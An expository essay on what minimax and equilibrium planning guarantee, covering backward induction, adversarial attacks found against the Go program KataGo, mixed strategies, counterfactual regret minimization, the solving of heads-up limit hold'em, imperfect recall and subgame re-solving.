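# What minimax and equilibrium planning guarantee under hidden information, chance, unknown opponents and hidden goals

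## What minimax planning guarantees when nothing is hidden

Minimax is a rule for choosing moves against an opponent. For each available move, the player works out the worst result the opponent's replies could lead to, then picks the move whose worst result is best. The rule completely solves simple games such as tic-tac-toe, and Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a version of it.

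In a two-player game that ends after finitely many moves, a minimax player can name a result in advance and provably get at least that against any opponent, provided that both players see everything that has happened, chance plays no part, and whatever one side wins the other loses. Chess and Go meet these conditions. Most situations outside board games break at least one of them, and how the guarantee weakens depends on which.

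### A tree with four leaves

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Each node is a position, each branch is a legal move, and each leaf is a finished game with a payoff. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so a single number at each leaf gives both players' payoffs. The players are Max, who wants the number high, and Min, who wants it low.

Suppose Max moves first, either left or right. Min sees the move and replies, which ends the game. On the left, Min chooses between leaves worth 3 and 5 to Max. On the right, the leaves are worth 2 and 9.

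Backward induction solves this game from the end. Min would take the 3 on the left and the 2 on the right, so going left is worth 3 to Max and going right is worth 2. Max therefore goes left, and the game is worth 3. Changing the largest payoff from 9 to 900 would not change Max's choice, because Min would still avoid it.

The same procedure works on any finite tree. Let $v(x)$ be the value of position $x$. At a leaf, $v(x)$ is the payoff; where Max moves, it is the largest $v$ among the next positions; where Min moves, it is the smallest. Because the tree is finite, working up from the leaves eventually gives the value of the starting position. Game theorists usually credit the underlying result to Ernst Zermelo, who argued in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. The theorem establishes that one of these is true but doesn't determine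 which, and the answer is still unknown.

A strategy is a full plan that tells a player what to do in every situation it could meet. Max has only two strategies here, left and right. Min has four, because a plan for Min must include a reply to each of Max's moves, even the one that Max never makes. Laid out as a table, with Max's payoff in the cells:

| | Min would take 3 or 2 | Min would take 3 or 9 | Min would take 5 or 2 | Min would take 5 or 9 |
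|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max goes left | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Max goes right | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

Max's lowest payoff is 3 in the left row and 2 in the right row. Left is therefore Max's maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case payoff, and 3 is Max's security level, the payoff it guarantees whatever Min does. If $u(s,t)$ is the payoff when Max plays $s$ and Min plays $t$, the security level is $\max_s \min_t u(s,t)$. The highest payoffs in the four columns are 3, 9, 5 and 9, so Min can hold Max to 3 by choosing the first column, which gives $\min_t \max_s u(s,t) = 3$. Because the two numbers are equal, 3 is the value of the game. Max can guarantee at least 3, and Min can prevent Max from getting more. When players move at the same time or hide something from each other, the two numbers can differ, and making them equal then requires mixed strategies, which choose moves at random with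 set probabilities.

A best response is the strategy that earns most against given strategies of the other players. If Min would take 3 after left and 9 after right, Max's best response is to go right and collect 9. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Max going left is in equilibrium with a Min who would take 3 after left and 2 after right. If Min would instead take 9 after right, a spectator would see the same game, but the strategies would not be an equilibrium because Max could do better by switching to right. Going left still guarantees Max 3 against that opponent, but it gives up the 6 extra points Max could have gained from Min's mistake.

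### Four properties of the exact solution

The guarantee that comes with an exact solution has four properties, and it is easy to take them for one.

1. The bound holds against every opponent. Going left yields 3 or 5 whether Min is a master, a beginner or a coin.
2. The bound holds in every single play. The 3 is a floor under each game, and Max doesn't need a long series for the luck to even out.
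3. The strategy needs no randomness. Max can announce "left" beforehand and lose nothing by it.
4. The planner can compute its move from the current position alone. Once play has gone left, comparing 3 with 5 takes no knowledge of how the players got there or of what waited on the right.

"Position" in the last of these must include everything that the rules make relevant. For example, most Go rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier board, so the stones currently on the board don't fully determine which moves are legal. If the position does include all of this, a planner can solve the game again at every turn and its floor never falls. If Min blunders towards the 5, the floor rises to 5.

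Going left also guarantees Max at least 3 when Min is indifferent, confused or friendly rather than hostile. The zero-sum assumption supports the other half of the minimax value, the claim that Max shouldn't expect more than 3, because Min then has the motive as well as the means to prevent it.

### Security guarantees and incentive guarantees

Suppose the tree is the same, but Min's interests need not be opposed to Max's. On the right, Min earns 4 at the leaf worth 9 to Max and only 1 at the leaf worth 2. Min will then choose the leaf worth 9, so Max can expect 9 by going right. Max can't get more than 5 on the left, whatever Min earns there, so Max should go right if it trusts Min's payoffs.

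The expected 9 rests on an incentive guarantee, a prediction that others will behave well because it is in their interest. It holds only if their payoffs are as assumed. The 3 on the left is a security guarantee, a bound that holds whatever the others do. If Min's payoffs are the reverse of those in the model, because of a grudge, a side deal or a mistake, Max goes right and gets 2.

Relying on incentives can still be sensible. If the model is right with probability $p$, and a wrong model means that Min takes the 2, going right earns $9p + 2(1-p)$ on average, which beats a sure 3 when $p$ exceeds 1/7. But $p$ has to come from evidence about Min, because backward induction on the tree can't supply it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also carries a security guarantee, which is probably why people so often confuse the two kinds of guarantee. In other games, a Nash equilibrium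 in general offers only the incentive guarantee.

### When the search stops early

All four properties belong to exact solutions, which are out of reach for most of the games people care about. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states. Practical programs search only some way ahead, then estimate the value of the positions they reach. Deep Blue made these estimates with a hand-built formula, while modern programs use a neural network trained to estimate who is winning.

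A single wrong estimate can break the guarantee. If the planner estimates the leaf worth 2 at 4 and gets the other three right, it values the right side at 4 and chooses it over the left side, which is worth 3. Min then moves to the misjudged leaf, and the planner gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have guaranteed.

A weaker theorem still holds for a search that examines every move to a fixed depth. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the value computed at the root is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the chosen move is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. But $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at any position the search might evaluate. Training makes a network accurate on average over its training positions, and nobody has a useful proof about its largest error. More computation doesn't turn the estimates into proofs either. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026)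 describes a large revision of opening tables for Go on a 9×9 board, far smaller than the standard 19×19. Most of the lines rated as draws kept that rating, but the evaluations of some variations changed a lot, which could not have happened if they had been exact.

### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

For some years this worry seemed academic. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo combines these with Monte Carlo tree search, which searches promising moves more than others. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a zero-sum game, and the training games could be expected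 to have exposed any simple trick for beating it.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and in games it could only place stones or pass. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, whereas a program in ordinary self-play models its opponent as itself. The adversary started from random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, then versions that searched more. The training aimed for something close to a best response to KataGo, without trying to raise the adversary's own security level.

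The first adversary was trained for 20.4 GPU-days, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. After a hard-coded restriction on passing was added to KataGo, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

So they ran the attack again on the patched program, and the new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo fails to anticipate. This "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, a level that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best humans, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. By symmetry, an exact player who took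 each colour half the time would score at least 50% against any opponent. KataGo's 2.7% therefore gives some idea of its exploitability, which is how far its worst-case result falls below the value of the game.

More search helped, but the adversary still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Through most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. So on these positions $\varepsilon$ is nearly as large as the whole range of possible evaluations.

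The adversary plays Go badly and loses even to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. This is what one would expect from a best response to one particular opponent, and it rules out the explanation that the researchers had simply trained a stronger program. The weakness wasn't confined to one network. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the trick himself to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional all but unbeatable.

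### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the hardened program, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, took up the question of defence systematically. They attacked later KataGo networks that had more than twice as much of this training. They also built a defence of their own, nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the victim then learned to beat it. For a third test they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which reads the board through small local windows, with a vision transformer, on the theory that a local reading was what made large rings hard to judge.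 They trained fresh adversaries against each. The main results from both papers:

| Program under attack | Kind of attack | Adversary's win rate | Victim's visits per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 97.3% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | "gift" | 91% | 512 | Tseng and colleagues |
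| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The "gift" attack causes a new kind of failure. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. KataGo blunders in these positions even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

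The win rates in the table are hard to compare because the victims used different amounts of search and the attackers used different amounts of training compute. The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. One adversary, trained from an early checkpoint with less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round victim, won 81% of games when that victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The adversary in the table needed 26% of the victim's training compute. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and that over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They leave open the possibility that training against a large enough collection of attacks would remove the vulnerability.

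The defended programs learned the versions of the trick in their training data, but not the general idea. A human who has seen the trick once can handle a larger ring, or one with a different shape inside, without much trouble. There are combinatorially many ways to build such a ring, and an adversary needs only one that still works.

### Since 2024

Evidence from Nim counts against the idea that self-play leaves weaknesses in Go only because the game has too many positions to cover. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The game has a simple exact solution. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move loses against correct play exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the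 player to move can win by taking two objects from the heap of three.

Zhou and Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), predicted that programs trained like KataGo would struggle with Nim and related games on large enough boards, because which player is winning depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even). A learner needs the whole position to work out parity, and knowing most of it doesn't help. Self-play also produces wrong labels, and a modest rate of them can leave the learner guessing. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work, and in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis describes programs that become competitive at Nim but miss the best move in many positions. Parity is unusually hard for neural networks to learn, so Nim may overstate the problem for other games, but it does show that self-play can fail to find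 a short, complete solution when one exists.

Two stories from the summer of 2026 add little to what is known about KataGo's weaknesses. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1. He had a two-stone handicap, and had said beforehand that humans cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the deciding game he protected his lead with quiet territorial play. The three-game match tested ordinary playing strength with a head start, and Shin doubted that he could repeat the result consistently.

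Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that "even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." An exact minimax player would have the same trait. In a lost position every move has the value of a loss, so backward induction gives no reason to prefer the move most likely to confuse a human.

In August the former world champion Ke Jie claimed on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they were stupid, even after giving the machine nine stones, as 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He was speaking informally and not reporting a test, but he was probably describing the weakness that Wang and colleagues had demonstrated three years earlier, because the details match closely.

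It is unclear whether the newest networks still have this weakness. KataGo's training site announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026, almost two years newer than the last network that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and no one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against it.

Training against a population of strategies, instead of a single copy of the learner, may work better than patching. Tseng and colleagues point to such methods, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies from two of them with the policy that training started from. The test freezes a policy, trains a new opponent against it until the opponent stops improving, and counts how often the opponent succeeds. Almost all the population-trained policies were harder to exploit than the starting policy. However, the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent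 could succeed more often.

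## Hidden information turns a sure result into an average

Backward induction works because the player to move knows which position the game has reached. In many games the player doesn't know this, because the opponent has moved in secret or holds hidden cards. The player can still guarantee a result on average, but not in each play of the game.

Suppose two players each choose Heads or Tails in secret. Player 2 pays player 1 one point if both chose Heads, two points if both chose Tails, and nothing if the choices differ. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use this variant of the old game Matching Pennies as an example. Player 1's payoffs are:

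| | Player 2 chooses Heads | Player 2 chooses Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Tails | 0 | 2 |

Either choice can leave player 1 with nothing, so its security level without randomness is 0. The lowest ceiling player 2 can put on player 1's payoff without randomness is 1, by choosing Heads. These two numbers differ, so the game has no value when neither player can randomize.

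Randomising closes the gap. If player 1 chooses Heads with probability $q$, it earns $q$ on average when player 2 chooses Heads and $2(1-q)$ when player 2 chooses Tails. Raising $q$ increases the first average and lowers the second, so the worst case is best when they are equal, at $q = 2/3$. Player 1 then averages 2/3 whatever player 2 does, even if player 2 knows $q$ in advance. If player 2 chooses Heads with probability 2/3, both of player 1's options average 2/3, so player 1 can't average more and the value of the game is 2/3.

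The 2/3 is an average that no single play yields. Against Heads, player 1 gets 1 two times in three and otherwise 0. Against Tails, it gets 2 one time in three and otherwise 0. Over 100 plays with fresh draws, the expected total is about 67, with a standard deviation of up to 9.4, so a total in the fifties would not be unusual. Max's move in the four-leaf tree guaranteed 3 every time, but a single play here can yield 0.

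### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising closes the gap in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If $A$ is the table of payoffs to player 1, and $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixed strategies, then

$$\max_x \min_y x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x x^{\top} A y.$$

The left side can never exceed the right, with or without randomness, and the theorem establishes that they are equal. Even without the theorem, a maximin strategy guarantees player 1 the left-hand number by definition. The theorem implies that no other strategy guarantees more, and that neither player gains by hiding its probabilities. It also implies that the equilibrium strategies in these games are exactly the ones with the best worst case, so an algorithm that finds an equilibrium also finds a security guarantee.

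### The draw has to stay secret

Player 1 can publish the number 2/3, but it can't let player 2 see which side came up. If player 2 learns the draw before choosing, it will pick the other side, and player 1 will get 0 every time. If player 2 sees the draw only with probability $\lambda$, the most player 1 can secure falls to $\frac{2}{3}(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.6 when one draw in ten leaks.

In repeated play, a player must choose each option with the right frequency and make each choice unpredictable to an opponent who has seen all the earlier ones. Someone who plays Heads, Heads, Tails in rotation chooses Heads exactly two-thirds of the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern never pays anything. A computer program has the same problem if its opponent can guess the seed of its random-number generator.

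### Information sets and perfect recall

Most games with hidden information last longer than one move. Kuhn poker is a small example, with a deck of one jack, one queen and one king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. Player 1 can pass or bet one more chip, and whoever faces a bet can call it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. If player 1 has the queen, they cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king.

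An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as the two positions in which player 1 holds the queen. A strategy must prescribe the same behaviour at every position in an information set, because the player can't base its choice on something it doesn't know.

A player can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, the player picks one complete plan at random before the game starts and follows it. With a behavioural strategy, the player makes a separate random choice at each information set they reach. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which makes $2^6 = 64$ complete plans. A mixed strategy needs a probability for every plan, while a behavioural strategy needs only six probabilities. Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger research game with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than $10^{86}$ plans,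 according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*.

Any finite game can be written as a table with a row or column for each complete plan, so the minimax theorem is about mixed strategies over these plans. Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem makes the result usable. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) states that when a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every outcome the same probability whatever the other players do, so switching to the behavioural strategy preserves the player's security level.

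Perfect recall means that a player never forgets what it knew or did. Formally, the player reaches every position in a given information set of its own through the same sequence of its own information sets and actions. This makes the translation possible. To find the behavioural probability of an action at an information set, we take all the plans whose earlier moves lead there and calculate what share of their total probability belongs to plans that choose that action. With perfect recall, these are the same plans for every position in the set, so the share doesn't depend on which position is the true one.

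### Measuring a shortfall

A strategy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case average. In Heads or Tails, a player 1 who tosses a fair coin averages 1/2 against Heads and 1 against Tails. This strategy's worst case is 1/2, so its exploitability is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Always choosing Heads has an exploitability of 2/3.

Many papers use the word for a pair of strategies. They add up what a best response would earn against each one:

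$$b_1(\sigma_2) + b_2(\sigma_1),$$

where $b_1(\sigma_2)$ is the most that player 1 can earn against player 2's strategy $\sigma_2$, and $b_2(\sigma_1)$ is the reverse. The value of the game enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, and the sum is simply the two players' exploitabilities added together. The sum is zero only in equilibrium.

### Computing the guarantee with a linear program

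A linear program maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software reliably solves even large ones. For Heads or Tails, the program maximises $v$ subject to $v \le q$, $v \le 2(1-q)$ and $0 \le q \le 1$. The same approach works for any payoff table, but the table for a game like Leduc hold'em would need more than $10^{86}$ entries.

The sequence form avoids the table. It gives each sequence of a player's own moves a weight, which is the product of the probabilities with which the player chooses those moves. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker passes with the queen with probability 3/4, and calls half the time if player 2 then bets. The sequence "pass, call" has weight 3/8, and so does "pass, fold". Multiplying unknown probabilities would make the problem non-linear, so the program treats the weights as the unknowns. It requires the weights of "pass, call" and "pass, fold"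 to add up to the weight of "pass", and the weights of "pass" and "bet" to add up to 1.

Each leaf then contributes its payoff times three factors: the probability of the deal, player 1's weight and player 2's weight. For any fixed weights of player 1, finding player 2's most damaging reply is a linear program. Linear-programming duality turns this minimisation into an equivalent maximisation, so the planner can combine it with its own maximisation and solve a single program for the best worst case. The program grows roughly in line with the game tree rather than the number of plans. I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and Daphne Koller and colleagues developed it again in the 1990s. By 2005 it could handle a research version of poker with 3.94 million information sets. Full-sized poker was still far too large, because efficient methods for linear programs need memory that grows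 with the square of the number of information sets.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which needs much less memory than earlier methods. CFR makes two copies of a learner play against each other in simulation and adjusts both after every round to reduce their regret. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight. CFR uses regret only to compute the strategy, which remains effective against opponents that don't use regret minimization themselves.

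The method works like this:

1. Start both players with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. At each information set, compute what each action is worth against the opponent's current strategy.
3. Subtract what the player's current mix of actions is worth there, and add the difference to a running total for each action.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, counting a negative total as zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.
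5. Repeat, and output each player's average strategy over all rounds. The average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own moves were more likely to reach the information set.

Here are the first three rounds of Heads or Tails:

| Round | Player 1's chance of Heads | Player 2's chance of Heads | Player 1's totals afterwards (Heads, Tails) | Player 2's totals afterwards (Heads, Tails) |
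|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, −9/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1, −1/2 | 1/4, −2 |

In round 1, Tails is worth 1 to player 1, Heads is worth 1/2 and the even mix is worth 3/4. Tails is worth 1/4 more than the even mix and Heads 1/4 less, so player 1 switches entirely to Tails. Player 2 switches to Heads at the same time, and the players keep reacting to each other in later rounds. Their strategies change sharply from round to round, but the guarantee applies to the averages of those strategies.

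The argument is short. Player 1's average regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_1 = \max_{\sigma^*}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_1(\sigma^*,\sigma_2^t) - u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t)\right].$$

Playing one fixed strategy $\sigma^*$ against all of player 2's strategies in turn earns the same, on average, as playing it against their average $\bar\sigma_2$. The first part of the formula is therefore $b_1(\bar\sigma_2)$, the best-response payoff against that average. The same holds for player 2. When the two regrets are added, the payoffs the players actually received cancel out, because the game is zero-sum:

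$$R_1 + R_2 = b_1(\bar\sigma_2) + b_2(\bar\sigma_1).$$

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the two average strategies. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, neither average strategy can fall more than $2\varepsilon$ short of the game's value. After the three rounds above, the average regrets are 1/3 and 1/12, which add up to 5/12. Player 1's average strategy chooses Heads with probability 5/12 and guarantees 5/12 per play, a shortfall of 1/4. Player 2's average strategy chooses Heads with probability 5/6 and can lose 5/6 per play, a shortfall of 1/6. The shortfalls also add up to 5/12.

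In a larger tree, CFR has to judge an action at an information set without knowing the true position. It uses a counterfactual value, which weights each position by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there, as if the player itself had tried to get there:

$$v(I) = \sum_{z} w(z)\,r(z)\,u(z).$$

The sum runs over all leaves $z$ that play can reach through information set $I$. The weight $w(z)$ is the contribution of chance and the opponent to reaching $I$ on the way to $z$, $r(z)$ is the probability of then reaching $z$ under the current strategies, and $u(z)$ is the player's payoff at $z$.

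Suppose player 1 has passed with the queen and player 2 has bet, and that player 2 bets with every king and half of its jacks. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the jack gets weight 1/12 and the king 1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Folding loses 1 either way, for −1/4. Calling is better, so its total goes up. If player 2 bet with only a third of its jacks, calling and folding would both be worth −2/9. Player 1's best action with the queen therefore depends on how often player 2 bets with a jack, which in turn depends on how often player 1 calls with the queen. This means a planner can't solve this part of the tree in isolation, as it could when every move was visible, and refining a strategy during play needs extra safeguards.

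The central result of Zinkevich and colleagues is that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its separate information sets. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, give the resulting bound as

$$R_i \le \frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ the number of the player's information sets and $|A_i|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. For Heads or Tails, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 80,000 rounds.

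### Heads-up limit hold'em

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used CFR+, a variant of CFR, to compute a nearly exact solution to heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. No one had previously solved a nontrivial game with hidden information that people play competitively. The game has about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after merging those that differ only by symmetry. Plain CFR would have needed 262 terabytes of storage, which compression cut to 10.9. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines and made 1,579 passes through the game.

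CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the Heads or Tails example, Tails is player 2's better choice from round 3 on, but its total is so far below zero that plain CFR doesn't play it again until round 7. CFR+ plays it again in round 4.

The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. Results of single games have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, roughly 5,000 times as much, so the program can still lose any given hand or a whole evening of play. To set a threshold for exploitability, Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent who knows the perfect counter-strategy and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Against that opponent, a strategy with an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per game would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead at the end. The final strategy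 was below this threshold, so they called the game "essentially weakly solved".

The 0.986 figure comes from directly calculating the worst-case opponent's winnings over the entire game, not from the convergence theorem. With trillions of information sets and only 1,579 passes, the bound above is far too loose to be useful. Also, the theorem covers the average strategy, but Bowling and colleagues published the strategy from the last pass, after finding the average more exploitable.

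The original proof for CFR+ had a gap. The equation linking regret to exploitability assumes that both players update at the same time, but CFR+ updates them in turn. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) repeats a counterexample by Gabriele Farina and colleagues in which both players choose 0 or 1, and player X wins a point only if both choose 1. If both alternate between 0 and 1 in step and the algorithm updates them in turn, their regrets stay at zero, yet the exploitability of their average strategies stays at 1/2. The paper repairs the proof by showing that an update in CFR or CFR+ never makes a player's strategy worse against the opponent's current one, which rules out this kind of cycle. The poker result was unaffected because it rested on the direct calculation.

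For larger poker games, programs commonly merge similar information sets, solve the compressed game and translate the solution back to the full game. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as giving up some theoretical rigour to save space. A bound on exploitability in the compressed game doesn't carry over to the full one.

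### Players that forget

Both Kuhn's theorem and the CFR bound require perfect recall. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver passes several identical motorway exits and can't remember how many have gone by. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with three exits, where the driver earns 6 by continuing twice and then leaving, and 0 otherwise. All three exits belong to one information set, so the only complete plans are "always continue" and "always leave". Both earn 0, and so does any mixed strategy, because it picks one of these plans at the start and sticks to it. A driver who randomises separately at each exit, continuing with probability $c$, earns $6c^2(1-c)$ on average. The best choice is $c = 2/3$, which earns 8/9 on average.

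Forgetting can also make behavioural strategies worse than mixed ones. Suppose player 1 in Heads or Tails must choose twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and gets 0 unless the two agree. A mixed strategy that draws "Heads twice" with probability 2/3 and "Tails twice" with probability 1/3 still secures 2/3, but player 1 must be able to consult the same draw both times, which amounts to having a memory. If player 1 has to randomise separately each time, it does best by choosing Heads with probability $2-\sqrt{2}$, about 0.59. Both choices are then Heads about 34% of the time, and player 1's security level falls to about 0.34.

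Player 2 still can't hold player 1 below 2/3, because one of player 1's two consistent plans earns at least that much against any fixed probabilities player 2 uses. The maximin value is now 0.34 and the minimax value is 0.67, and the game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Player 1 still has a security guarantee, but it can no longer tell from that number how much it could get, and it now has a reason to hide its probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues analyse a penalty shoot-out with the same structure, in which the maximin value is 0 and the minimax value is 1. They also prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

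According to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), nearly all of game theory assumes perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues argue that even a computer may not satisfy this assumption. Designers may make a system delete data to protect privacy. A team whose members can't communicate behaves like a single player that keeps forgetting, and so do several copies of one program that have no record of each other's actions. The first superhuman programs for no-limit poker were designed to discard unimportant details of earlier play to save memory for the current decision. According to *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012), the CFR bound can fail in such a model, so those programs had to be judged by their results.

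### Games with infinitely many strategies

The minimax theorem also requires a finite number of strategies. Suppose each player names a whole number, and the one with the larger number wins a point from the other. Whatever probabilities player 1 uses, player 2 can name a number so large that player 1 beats it less than once in a thousand plays. The same is true with the roles reversed. Neither player can guarantee better than an almost certain loss, so the game has no value.

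Limiting the choices to a bounded range doesn't always give a game a value. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, the players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Player 1 loses a point if $y$ is greater than $x$ by less than 1/2, gets 0 if $y$ equals $x$ or $x + 1/2$, and wins a point otherwise. Even with mixed strategies, player 1 can't guarantee an average above 1/3, and player 2 can't guarantee to keep player 1's average below 3/7. This gap comes from sudden jumps in the payoff. If the payoff changes continuously with both choices, a game on this range does have a value. Sion and Wolfe's game would also have one if all its 0 payoffs were 1, or if they were all −1.

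## Planning one part of a game at a time

A chess program can plan from the current position without considering how the game got there. Poker programs also need a way to plan from partway through a game, because the bigger forms of poker are far too large to solve in advance. Heads-up limit hold'em, which Bowling and colleagues solved almost exactly, has roughly $10^{13}$ decision points. The no-limit form, in which players choose how much to bet, has about $10^{161}$.

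Programs for games of that size work in two stages. Before play they compute a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, in a stage called subgame re-solving, they compute a better strategy for the subgame, the part of the game they have reached. A program that re-solves carelessly ends up easier to beat than if it had stuck to the blueprint.

### Coin Toss

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game called Coin Toss to explain the problem. A fair coin lands Heads or Tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then either sells the coin or plays on, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. Player 1 gains half a point by selling Heads and loses half a point by selling Tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses a point if the guess is right and gains a point if it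 is wrong. Player 2 may also forfeit, which gives player 1 a point and is never sensible.

Suppose player 2 guesses Heads with probability $h$ and otherwise Tails. Playing on is then worth $1-2h$ to player 1 with a Heads coin and $2h-1$ with a Tails coin. For each coin, player 1 takes the better of playing and selling, so its best average is

$$\tfrac12\max\left(\tfrac12,\,1-2h\right)+\tfrac12\max\left(-\tfrac12,\,2h-1\right)=\left|h-\tfrac14\right|.$$

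Player 2 should therefore guess Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%, which holds player 1 to an average of 0. Player 1 can secure 0 by always selling, so 0 is the value of the game. (A sentence later in the paper has the two percentages the wrong way round. Guessing Heads 75% of the time would let player 1 average 0.5.)

The 25% comes from the selling prices, which belong to a branch that player 1 has already turned down by the time player 2 guesses. It can't come from the guessing part of the game, where Heads and Tails are symmetric. If Tails were the lucky side, player 2 should guess Heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing part would be exactly the same. A planner that looked only at the guessing part couldn't distinguish the two games.

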